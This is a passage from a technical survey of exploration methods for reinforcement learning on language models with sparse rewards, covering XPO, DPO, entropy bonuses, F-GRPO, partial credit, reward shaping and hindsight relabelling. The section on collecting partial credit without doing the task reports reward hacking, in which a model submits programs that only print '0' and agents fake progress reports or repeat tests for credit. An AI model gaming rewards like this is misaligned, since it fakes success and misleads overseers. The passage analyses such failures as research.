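Here r is the true reward and V* is the highest value any policy can achieve on the prompt after the penalty. For an output with a known reward, a lower π on the left implies a higher V on the right. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO therefore favors those that imply there is an output much better than the base model's. The policy can find such an output if it exists, and otherwise the next comparisons count against that policy.

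Xie and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons XPO needs depends on how well a single distribution, chosen with hindsight, could cover every policy the model can represent, and not on the base model's coverage. The measure of this, which is lower when coverage is better, can be small, but for a very flexible model it could approach the number of possible outputs. The guarantee also assumes that the trainer can find the policy that minimises the loss, which may be very hard for small β. It is consistent with the coverage lower bound of Foster and colleagues, which concerns sampling rather than comparisons.

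In a small experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with XPO scored 29.4% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3% when trained by the same procedure without the added term. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, it scored 27.2% with the term and 24.9% without it. Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with another random seed can move such scores by 3 to 4 points, so these differences could be due to chance.

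### Choosing which outputs people compare

A trainer can also keep the sampling unchanged and choose more carefully which outputs people judge. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had Gemini Nano, a small Google model, write 100 candidate outputs for each prompt. An algorithm chose two of them for comparison, and a reward model learned from the result. The judge was a simulator built on the larger Gemini Pro. Its choices matched about 75% of the human preferences in a standard dataset.

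The best algorithm used ten small reward networks, whose disagreements showed where the reward was uncertain. It picked a network at random, took the candidate that network scored highest, and repeated this until it had two different candidates. Both outputs in the comparison therefore had some chance of being the best. Another algorithm chose the pair on which the networks disagreed most. It did well at first but later fell behind, possibly because it used comparisons on outputs that were already known to be poor.

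With the best algorithm, the team needed only about 3,000 comparisons to match the result of 30,000 passive ones. But this required more sampling, because the algorithm chose each pair from 100 candidates. That comes to about 300,000 outputs, compared with 60,000 for the passive method, which generates two per comparison. Gemini Nano itself never changed, and the final system chose the best of 100 outputs according to the reward model. If only one output in 10,000 is good, a set of 100 candidates contains a good one about 1% of the time, regardless of how the algorithm chooses among them.

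Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that feedback could lead to superhuman ideas, because people may recognise an ingenious idea among millions that a model generates. Their method would reduce the human effort needed to find that idea, but the model would still have to generate it.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, does train the language model as comparisons arrive. It sampled 16 outputs per prompt from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and chose the pair whose predicted winner varied most across 100 reward networks. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched ordinary RLHF using 200,000 comparisons from a fixed dataset. Part of the gain came from updating the language model continually, so that later outputs came from a better model. The judge was again a simulator. The reported 1,000-fold saving at a million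 comparisons is extrapolated from these results.

### Preserving variety in reasoning models

When a program checks the answers, judgements cost almost nothing and good outputs are the scarce resource. Most exploration methods for reasoning models therefore try to keep the policy's outputs varied. The traditional measure of variety is the *entropy* of the next-token distribution,

H = −Σ π(t) log π(t)

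summed over all tokens t. It is zero when the policy is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. An *entropy bonus* adds λH to the training objective, with λ setting its strength.

Plyusov and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen2.5-7B, using groups of eight rollouts and averaging scores over six mathematics benchmarks. They also tested GRPO with a lower learning rate and no other changes.

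| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 37.8% | 69.2% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 37.8% | 69.5% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 37.2% | 72.0% |
| F-GRPO | 38.6% | 70.3% |
| Differential smoothing | 37.7% | 73.8% |

GRPO lost some of the base model's coverage, and the entropy bonus restored most of it. Training more gently did almost as well. Two methods ended with slightly more coverage than the base model, but it is unclear from these averages whether those methods solved problems the base model never solved or became more reliable on problems it solved very rarely.

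An entropy bonus is also risky when successes are scarce. In a group with no successes, the bonus may be the only thing changing the policy, and it makes the policy more random whether or not that helps. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that an entropy bonus reduced Qwen2.5-32B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 48.6% to 23.3%. The bonus made irrelevant words more likely along with useful ones.

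*Looser clipping* raises the limit on how much one batch can increase a token's probability. The standard limit is a factor of 1.2, and DAPO uses 1.28. After ten batches, a token that starts at 1% could reach at most about 6% under the standard limit, but nearly 12% under DAPO's. Rare tokens in successful rollouts can therefore become likely sooner. Huang and colleagues found that looser clipping raised Qwen3-14B's average score from 51.1% to 56.2% when they reused each batch for several updates. Plain GRPO reached 57.4% with fresh rollouts for every update, so the looser limit mainly compensated for reusing old samples. Looser clipping doesn't help in a group with no successful rollout.

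*Training for pass@k* makes pass@k itself the objective. For a single prompt, its gradient is

k × (1 − p)^(k−1) × ∇p

For k = 8, optimizing pass@k (the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds) multiplies the ordinary gradient by about 7.5 when the success rate p is 1% and by 0.06 when p is 50%. Training therefore puts little weight on perfecting easy prompts at the expense of hard ones. But if every sample in a group fails, the estimate of ∇p is zero, and multiplying it by eight still gives zero. The POPE study of hard mathematics problems got negative results from both pass@k objectives and exploration bonuses.

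Huang and colleagues' own method, Lp-Reg, protects unlikely tokens that may open a new line of reasoning, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "however". GRPO tends to suppress these because they often occur in failed rollouts. At each position, Lp-Reg takes the policy's distribution, removes every token less than 2% as likely as the top one, and rescales the rest. It then penalises the policy for moving away from this filtered distribution, but only if the sampled token meets three conditions:

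- its probability is among the lowest 1% in the batch (0.5% for the larger model)
- it survived the filter
- its advantage is negative

With this rule, Qwen3-14B averaged 60.2%, compared with 57.5% for the next best method. A larger model trained with the rule for 3,000 steps without collapsing. Because of the third condition, the rule helps only in groups that already contain a success.

### Giving rare successes more weight

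Plyusov and colleagues designed F-GRPO to counter the loss of correct but unusual methods. The risk of this loss depends on group size. In the earlier example, a model solves a problem by a common method 10% of the time and by an unusual one 0.5% of the time. The harm comes from groups that contain both correct and incorrect outputs but no example of the unusual method. With two rollouts, this happens 18% of the time, because most groups that small produce no update. The figure rises to 55% with eight rollouts and 82% with 32, then falls to 8% with 512, because a group that large usually contains the unusual method.

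The best group size for variety can be very small or very large. In one set of experiments, GRPO's pass@256 was 75.0% with groups of two, 64.1% with groups of eight and 70.1% with groups of 32.

F-GRPO multiplies every advantage in a group by

(1 − s)^γ

where s is the share of correct rollouts and γ is usually 0.5. A group with one success in eight keeps 94% of its weight, and a group with seven keeps 35%. With eight rollouts, F-GRPO matched the pass@256 that GRPO achieved with 32. A group with no successes gets the full weight of 1, but its advantages are still zero.

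Preserving variety on some prompts might still help with others. Plyusov and colleagues tested mazes that each had a single accepted path, so pass@256 could rise only if the model solved more mazes. Models trained with F-GRPO solved 76% to 97% of the mazes within 256 attempts, depending on the group size, compared with 67% to 77% for GRPO. At least part of this advantage came from losing less coverage early in training, so it is weak evidence that F-GRPO helps models solve mazes they could not solve at the start.

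### Exploring under varied instructions

A trainer can vary the model's outputs by changing the prompt. In August 2026, Dilkes and colleagues introduced *instruction-conditioned exploration*, which adds general advice to a problem during training, such as a suggestion to look for symmetry. In each group of eight rollouts, five had a different instruction each and three had none. Ordinary reinforcement learning trained the model on all eight, while a second objective trained it to give the correct outputs without seeing the instructions, since nobody would know which instruction to supply in normal use.

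Unlike reweighting, this can put a success into a group that would otherwise have had none. Whether it does depends on the model. On 120 competition problems, the instructions raised the pass@256 of the untrained Qwen3-1.7B from 51.2% to 54.4%, a gain of about four problems, but lowered Qwen3-4B's from 63.3% to 55.8%.

The training results followed the same pattern. The smaller model averaged 25.6% on single attempts, compared with 24.4% for DAPO, while the larger one did no better than DAPO. Even for the smaller model, the extra coverage did not carry over to sampling without the instructions, where its pass@256 after training was 47.5%, below both DAPO's 48.3% and the base model's 51.2%. The method improved the smaller model's accuracy, but there is no sign that it increased the number of hard problems the final model could solve. Comparing pass@k with and without the instructions before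 training takes little compute and shows whether they are worth trying.

### Signs that exploration is failing

Entropy can become too low or too high. If it falls towards zero, the policy keeps producing nearly the same output, and drawing more rollouts adds little. If it keeps rising while the success rate stalls or falls, the policy is probably becoming random. When Huang and colleagues removed the part of Lp-Reg that filters out irrelevant tokens, entropy rose sharply and accuracy collapsed. In the successful run, entropy fell at first, rose slowly as accuracy improved, and then levelled off.

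High entropy alone is poor evidence of useful exploration. In Huang and colleagues' data, the positions with the highest entropy were often mathematical notation or line breaks, where a different choice hardly affects the reasoning. A trainer should read some of the rollouts to see whether they contain different approaches, and track the share that hit the token limit, which Dilkes and colleagues saw rise in several unstable runs.

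The most direct way to test an exploration method is to choose a fixed set of zero-reward prompts before training, count how many the plain policy later solves, and compare that count with a control run that doesn't use the method but gets the same number of attempts. If entropy and the variety of wording rise but the count does not, the method is producing more varied failures.

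## Using feedback that ranks or grades failed outputs

Under a pass/fail reward, a nearly correct answer and a page of gibberish both get zero. A person comparing the two can say which is better, and a checker that counts passed tests can give them different scores. Rankings and graded scores therefore keep the policy changing when the success rate p is zero, where GRPO with a pass/fail reward would have no gradient. Whether these changes bring the policy closer to a success depends on which failures are ranked or scored higher.

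### From comparisons to rewards

Comparisons only put outputs in order, while policy gradient methods need numbers. The usual way to get them is the *Bradley-Terry model* from 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden reward r, and that a judge prefers output 1 to output 2 with probability

P(1 preferred to 2) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If two clips have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. If one clip's reward is higher by 1, the chance that the person prefers it is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. To train a reward model, the trainer looks for the rewards that make the recorded judgements most probable. Christiano and colleagues also assume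 that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human judges sometimes err even when one clip is far better.

The formula contains only the difference between two rewards, so adding 100 to the reward of every output for a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. Comparisons therefore can't show whether any output is acceptable, since the best of a hundred failures still gets the highest reward of the hundred. The trainer needs a separate test for whether the policy has started to produce acceptable outputs.

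### How far a reward can lift a rare output

With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy has a simple form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. So perfect training multiplies the base model's probability for each output by a factor that depends only on the reward.

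Suppose one good output has a probability of one in a million, and all the others share a lower reward. Its odds against the rest start at 1 to 999,999, and training multiplies them by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is its lead in reward. To reach even odds, it needs

Δ = β × ln(999,999) ≈ 13.8β

The last column of the table shows how often a Bradley-Terry judge would prefer an output with the required lead.

| Starting probability | Lead needed for even odds | Lead if β = 0.1 | Comparisons won with that lead |
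|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6β | 0.46 | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2β | 0.92 | 72% |
| 1 in a million | 13.8β | 1.38 | 80% |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7β | 2.07 | 89% |
| 0 | no lead is enough | – | – |

With a weak penalty, a fairly mild preference can make a very rare output common. But with β = 1, the one-in-a-million output would need a lead of 13.8, so it could lose only about one comparison in a million.

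An output with probability zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but one in 10³⁰ is zero in practice. The trainer will never sample the output, so no judge will see it and the reward model's estimate of its reward will be a guess. The formula describes the result of perfect training and doesn't reduce the sampling needed to find the output.

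If the trainer resets the reference policy after every round, as Huang, Jiang and colleagues propose, the rounds' factors multiply. Ten rounds with a lead of 1.38β each would bring a one-in-a-million output to even odds. The judge also compares newer and better outputs each round.

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO's implied reward from the formula for π*. Solving it for the reward gives β × log(π*/π_base) plus a term that contains Z(x). That term is the same for both outputs in a comparison, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO therefore minimises

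loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_base(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_base(y_l | x)] )

where y_w is the preferred output, y_l is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Pairs that the policy's implied rewards put in the wrong order have the largest effect on the update. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

The loss depends on the relative probability of the two outputs, so training can also reduce it by making both rarer, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. If both are failures, this may do no harm, but the lost probability goes to outputs that nobody has compared. The original DPO method also uses a fixed set of comparisons, usually of outputs sampled from the base model, so nobody judges anything new that the policy starts to produce during training.

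### A backflip learned from random movements

Human comparisons can take a policy from no acceptable behaviour to reliable success, as Christiano and colleagues showed by training a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips. Hopper started with a random policy, so a checker that rewarded only completed backflips would probably have had nothing to reward. A person, however, can prefer the clip in which the robot jumps a little higher or turns a little further. After 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. Another robot learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg.

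Results in the racing game Enduro were similar. An agent that drives at random has trouble passing other cars, so a standard algorithm learned little from the game's own score. Human judges tended to prefer any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their judgements did better than the one trained on the score. Human feedback was less useful in Qbert, another Atari game, where the agent never learned to complete the first level. The researchers suspect that one- to two-second clips of Qbert are too confusing to judge.

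Ranking or grading failed outputs suits robot movement because a small change to the policy changes the movement slightly, and a person can see whether the result looks more like the target, such as a backflip. Failed proofs can be harder to rank, since two wrong proofs can differ in many ways without either being closer to a correct one, and even an expert may not know which to prefer.

A reward model also has to be updated as the policy changes. If it is trained only on poor outputs, it learns which features make some of them worse than others, and those features may not identify good outputs. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies, because the reward model had captured only part of the game's objective. Gathering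 comparisons throughout training prevented such failures.

The KL penalty offers some protection by keeping the policy near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate. But acceptable outputs that are rare under the base model lie outside that region. A strong penalty keeps them rare, while a weak one lets the policy move to outputs that the reward model may misjudge. Collecting new comparisons is the best way to resolve this conflict, if the judge can still tell which output is better.

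### Learning from pairs of weak answers

Comparisons can also improve a model when both answers are worse than its own. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took a public collection of answer pairs and kept only answers from models weaker than the ones they wanted to train. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 63.9% on eight benchmarks before this training. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers lowered its average to 56.1%, since the model learned to imitate worse answers. DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5%.

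A simpler experiment shows the mechanism. Its measure of quality was the number of sections with bold headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 such sections per answer.

| Training | Sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 sections | 6.1 |

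The model learned to add sections from answers that had fewer sections than its own. Nothing in training limited how many it added, and it ended up turning nearly every word into a heading. A comparison shows which way to change outputs but not how far to change them, so training can go past good outputs as well as fall short of them.

On a larger scale, the team trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which initially averaged 57.2% on 11 benchmarks. The preferred answers came from Qwen 2.5 3B, a model of about the same strength (57.5%), and the rejected ones from its 1.5B version. Training raised the average to 63.4%, compared with 63.0% for the original Tülu 3 comparisons, which use answers from much stronger models and GPT-4o as the judge. The average still rose to 59.3% when the preferred answers came from the 1.5B model (45.8%) and the rejected ones from a 0.5B model. Nobody had to judge individual pairs,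 because the team assumed that the larger model's answer was better. GPT-4o agreed with this rule 80.5% of the time.

Geng and colleagues proved a version of the effect for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes. A model here is a direction in space, and its quality is its cosine similarity α with the true direction. The student has similarity α₀ and learns to prefer the labels of a better teacher (α_c) to those of a worse one (α_r). Training can improve the student if

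(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap

where the overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers points in the same wrong direction as the student's own errors. Take teachers with similarities of 0.3 and 0.1, which classify 60% and 53% of inputs correctly, and a student with 0.8, which gets 80% right. The left side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the student can improve if the overlap is below 0.09. In spaces with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly at right angles, and the overlap is usually tiny. The left side shrinks as the student improves, however, and training for too long teaches the student the teachers' errors.

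Performance stopped rising once the average gap in quality between paired answers exceeded about 0.55 on a five-point scale. Training Tülu to prefer answers from a 72B Qwen model over those from the 14B or 32B versions made it worse. Both answers in each pair were much better than Tülu's own, and DPO reduced the probability of both.

This evidence is encouraging but indirect for a task with a success rate near zero. Tülu already solved 31.2% of MATH problems before the training, which raised the figure to 42.6%. The experiments show that weak pairs can strengthen an ability a model already has, but they don't show that weak pairs can produce a first success.

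### When the climb reaches good outputs

A series of small improvements can reach outputs that direct sampling would practically never find. If a good output requires five improvements, and each appears in one of 20 samples once the previous one has become typical, finding all five takes about 100 samples, plus the training in between. If the improvements are independent, finding all five together in one output from the base model would take about 20⁵, or 3.2 million, samples. Progress stops at any stage where the policy can't produce a better output or the judge doesn't rank it higher.

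Training can also stall at a mediocre output that the policy produces easily. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied a policy with one best output (reward 1), one mediocre output (0.8) and many bad ones (−1). If the best output starts out much rarer than the mediocre one, exact policy gradient training first moves nearly all the probability to the mediocre output. This makes the best output even rarer, by the same mechanism that destroyed coverage in Huang, Jiang and colleagues' work.

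If the mediocre output earns a reward of 0.8, the time needed to nearly reach the maximum reward grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13), where p is the best output's starting probability. If it earns the lowest reward instead, the time grows no faster than 1/p. The gap grows without limit as p shrinks, but slowly. Ignoring constants, the bounds differ by a factor of about three when p is one in a million. The proof uses exact gradients, which take account of every output. But if the trainer works from samples and gives no credit for mediocre outputs, the model learns nothing until the best one is sampled.

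The mediocre output's similarity to the best one also affects whether it is an obstacle. Shang and colleagues proved that training may never reach the best output if making the mediocre one more likely lowers the best output's score. If it raises that score, the mediocre output need not be an obstacle. Rewarding a proof with one faulty step is therefore more promising than rewarding a polite refusal to attempt the proof, even if a judge rates them equally.

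The team saw the danger when it trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints on its answers, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, training with the half-point reward could leave it satisfying only that one, while training with the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases in which the model learned both constraints quickly with the half-point reward but failed to learn them with the all-or-nothing reward.

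### Partial credit and a delayed jump

In programming, a graded score is easy to compute, because a checker can count how many tests a program passes. *RL Grokking Recipe* tested how much such a score helps on a task where the model has no visible success. Its benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions. In one family of puzzles, called HAS, the model must program a factory that accepts only tapes containing a given sequence, such as green-green-red-blue-blue.

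Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 0% at pass@128 on this family's 100 test puzzles, so its average success rate was probably below about 0.023%, though not necessarily zero. The researchers trained it with GRPO on 742 other puzzles from the family, with 48 puzzles per step and 16 rollouts for each:

- With a pass/fail reward, training went nowhere, because no rollout earned anything.
- With the share of tests passed as the reward, the partial score rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps. Fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test.
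- With about 100 steps of per-test credit followed by the pass/fail reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for some 450 more steps. It then shot up, and the final model solved practically all the test puzzles.

The 450 flat steps contained about 346,000 rollouts, which would include about 35 successes at a success rate of 0.01%, or about 350 at 0.1%. The model was therefore probably learning from scattered successes during those steps. The equation dp/dt = p²(1 − p)² also predicts a long plateau followed by a rapid rise for a policy with a very low initial success rate. Per-test credit seems to have raised the success rate enough for ordinary training to take over, but it did not teach the model to solve the puzzles.

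The researchers also found two ways to make the jump happen sooner. One was to put up to three earlier successes back into the group when a puzzle came up again, but improvement after the jump was then slower. The other was to show the model which tests it had failed and let it continue, which made training less stable.

A 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model also showed a delayed jump on the same family, as did Qwen on a related one, though Qwen's performance there later collapsed as training continued. But the recipe failed on a harder family, PREPEND, where the partial score rose modestly and levelled off and the model never solved a puzzle. A rising partial score therefore does not guarantee full success later.

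### Why partial credit often adds nothing

Per-test credit has performed poorly on a broader mix of problems. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 3,521 programming problems, once with a pass/fail reward and once with the share of tests passed as the reward. They used GRPO and RLOO, a similar algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

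| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, pass/fail | Pass@1, per-test | Pass@16, pass/fail | Pass@16, per-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

In the first setting, per-test credit sped up early learning but did not lead to a better model or make harder problems solvable. Per-test credit and pass/fail rewards gave the same result on 97% of the training problems, and the remaining 97 problems split almost evenly between them (52 to 45). Li and colleagues also tried DELTA's recipe, using per-test credit for the first 256 of 768 steps and pass/fail after that. This scored 40.6% at pass@1 and 57.8% at pass@16, practically the same as using pass/fail throughout.

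To find the cause, the team examined 392 problems on which all 16 programs in a group had failed. They applied one small update based on per-test credit and measured how the probability of a known correct program changed. On average, the probability hardly changed, but it rose clearly when they added a correct program to the group.

Failures in the same group had been pushing the model in opposite directions. One problem was to compute, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers. A brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, while a program with a better approach but a logical error passed fewer. Per-test credit therefore gave more reward to the approach that could never work. Li and colleagues had a language model sort the failures into those that needed a small repair and those that took a wrong approach. In 57% of the 392 problems, the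 update would make some program with a wrong approach more likely and some repairable program less likely. The labels are approximate, but this result fits the measured lack of progress.

The two studies are compatible. All the puzzles in the HAS family can be solved by much the same method, so a success on one can help with hundreds of others. Li and colleagues used thousands of different problems, many of which the models could already solve, so pass/fail rewards had plenty of successes to reinforce. A short phase of per-test credit is worth trying when an entire family of similar tasks earns no reward, but there is little reason to expect it to help on an ordinary mixture of problems.

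### Collecting partial credit without doing the task

A policy can also learn to earn partial credit in ways unrelated to the task. *Agnostics* (2025) trained Qwen 3 4B to program in Lua, giving it 1 point for a program that passed every test and 0.2 points for one that ran without an error but produced a wrong answer. The model increasingly submitted what it called a "draft", such as a program that only printed "0". Its rate of full solutions ended well below that of a model trained without partial credit.

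Printing "0" earns 0.2 every time. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability q and crashes with probability c, it earns q + 0.2 × (1 − q − c) on average, which is more than 0.2 only if q is greater than c/4. A model whose honest programs crash 40% of the time therefore scores higher by printing "0" if it solves fewer than 10% of the problems. This makes partial credit easiest to exploit on problems the model rarely solves, which are also the ones that seem to need it.

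Making the partial reward smaller does not always help. If one program in a group of eight earns 0.2 and the others earn nothing, GRPO divides that program's difference from the mean reward by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to the reward. The program's advantage is therefore 2.65, the same as if it had fully succeeded. The size of the partial reward matters only when the group also contains full successes.

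Some designs make the credit harder to fake. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) gives an agent credit for each stage that its program completes, such as loading the data. A separate copy of the language model, which isn't updated during training, inserts print statements that report these stages. If the agent wrote them itself, it could learn to print "loaded data" without loading anything. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) rewards software agents for good working habits, such as repairing a program and testing it again. A language model judges these habits, and an agent could earn credit from it by running the same test several times. *Lean4AgenticRL* therefore adds automatic checks for repeated and empty commands. These checks can only subtract points, so an agent can't earn reward from them.

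### Rewarding intermediate steps

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved that process rewards can guide a policy to a solution one step at a time if the checker is always right about partial work. Some real checkers score a partial solution by completing it many times and counting the successes. If every completion fails, every step scores zero, and the process reward has the same problem as the outcome reward. Step-level credit also failed to start a model learning on a graph-search task that it never solved.

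Process rewards have worked better when the model already succeeds sometimes. *FLARE* (2026) trained a language model to judge the steps of a programming agent and added its scores to the final pass/fail result. With the same starting model and number of rollouts, the agent did better on all four benchmarks than with the final result alone. But the agent could also learn from the final result alone, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the step scores would have helped at a success rate of zero.

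Rewards for steps can also change which behaviour is best. In a well-known case from 1998, an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in circles instead, because each loop earned it more of the reward meant to guide it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such faults to the form of the extra reward. Their solution, *potential-based shaping*, gives each state s a potential Φ(s), which is an estimate of how promising it is. A move from s to s′ then earns

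F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, at most 1, discounts later rewards. With γ = 1, riding towards the goal earns exactly as much as riding away again loses, so a full circle earns nothing. With a lower γ, the steps of a circle can each earn something, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why looping still does not pay. Over a whole run, nearly all the terms cancel, and the total is the same for every policy that starts from the same state.

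The best policy with shaping is therefore also the best without it. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that any other reward for transitions may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task. In tasks that end, the final potential must also not depend on what the agent did. Otherwise, an agent could gain by stopping in a promising state. The usual choice is a final potential of zero, which *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires.

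For GRPO, the same property makes this kind of shaping useless. An agent's draft program might pass none of ten tests, then three, then seven, before the agent submits it. If the potential is the share of tests passed, and zero after submission, the agent earns 0.3, then 0.4, then −0.7. These rewards sum to zero, as they do for every other rollout on that prompt, so if all the rollouts in a group fail, they get the same total reward and GRPO learns nothing from them. Ordinary per-test credit does give a signal, because the agent keeps it after submission, but it lacks the guarantee.

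Potential-based shaping can speed up algorithms that update their estimates of the value of each state and action step by step. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that such a learner makes the same updates as one without shaping whose initial estimates come from the potential. Shaping therefore gives the learner a first guess about which states are promising, which saves a lot of exploration when the guess is good but can slow learning when it is bad.

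### Treating a failure as a success at another task

A failed attempt at one problem may solve another. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) illustrates this with a row of n bits, each 0 or 1. The agent flips one bit at a time and earns a reward only when the row matches a target. A row of 40 bits has about a trillion possible values, and standard algorithms fail on longer rows because they never produce a success. The method stores each failed attempt a second time, with the row the agent reached as the target. At least half of the stored attempts then contain a success, and the agent gradually learns to reach any target it is given.

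This works only if the goal is part of the policy's input, because otherwise the policy could not connect its actions with the new goal. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) adds that the learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from attempts that the current policy did not make for that goal. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) points out that the trainer also needs a way to work out which goal an outcome satisfies. For a robot that pushes an object, that goal is the place where the object came to rest.

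Some language tasks meet these conditions. If a model has to make 24 from 3, 7 and 8 but produces 3 × (7 + 8) = 45, the trainer can change the target in the prompt to 45. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) uses this method for multi-step arithmetic. For agents that follow written instructions, *AgentHER* (2026) has a language model write a new instruction that the failed run did fulfil. The method accepts this instruction only if the run's observations support every factual claim in it and two independent language models are confident that the run fulfilled it. Without such checks, the relabelled data could contain many false successes.

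Learning the relabelled tasks must also help the model learn the original one. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the method to robots that follow language instructions and cannot yet do the target task. It trains the policy on whatever its failed attempts accomplished and relies on that progress carrying over to the target task. For example, a robot that learns to pick up the wrong cup has learned most of what it needs to pick up the right one. Failures in mathematics are harder to relabel, because a wrong answer to a geometry problem is seldom the right answer to another problem worth posing, and a faulty proof usually proves nothing.

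## Making the task easier first

Hindsight relabelling changes the task after a failed attempt. A trainer can also make the task easier beforehand, so that the policy succeeds often enough to learn, and then work back towards the original. The trainer might add easier instances of the same task, start the policy partway through a solution, or have a language model write variants of the target problem. Each method raises the success rate p on the tasks the policy practises, but it helps only if what the policy learns carries over to the original task. Studies disagree about how often that happens.

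### A graph search that only easier graphs could start

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) uses a simple search task. The model receives a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, which has several branches running out from a centre, and must write out the path from the centre to a given tip. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved the hard version, which had ten branches of ten nodes each. Picking a branch at random and following it without mistakes would give the right answer a tenth of the time, so the model evidently couldn't follow a branch reliably.

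They tried four algorithms:

- Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that leaves out the division by the standard deviation
- VinePPO, which completes the solution several times from before and after each step, and credits the step with the change in the success rate
- Progress Rewards, which does the same but has a different policy, the "prover", write the completions
- best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, which rewards the model for getting at least one of N attempts right and so encourages variety

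On graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%, all four algorithms learned the task. On the hard graphs, none ever earned a reward, even though Prakash and Buvanesh trained the two that assign credit to individual steps for about five times as long as the others.

No step received credit, because every completion failed. Prakash and Buvanesh then ran Progress Rewards with much stronger provers, which could solve 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. About half of the steps now received some credit, but the model still learned nothing useful and often filled its output with repeated characters. They suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model, so steps that helped a prover didn't help the model. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning puts very large negative weights on failures when nearly everything fails, and this also made the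 model repeat itself.

Changing the training data worked after changing the algorithm had failed. The table shows results for plain Dr. GRPO, and each mixture contains equal numbers of every kind of graph.

| Graphs added to the hard ones | Did the model learn the hard graphs? | What it learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Nothing |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | No | Look up the answer in the list, with no backtracking |
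| 2 branches of 5 nodes | No | Try two branches, then answer |
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | Yes, about 85% solved | Search the branches |
| All three kinds | Yes | Search the branches |

The graphs in the two unsuccessful mixtures were easy enough for the model to earn rewards, but it could solve them with a shortcut that is useless on a graph with ten long branches. Because it is often hard to know in advance which tasks allow such shortcuts, Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available difficulty level. The shortcuts did no harm when the mixture also contained graphs that required a real search.

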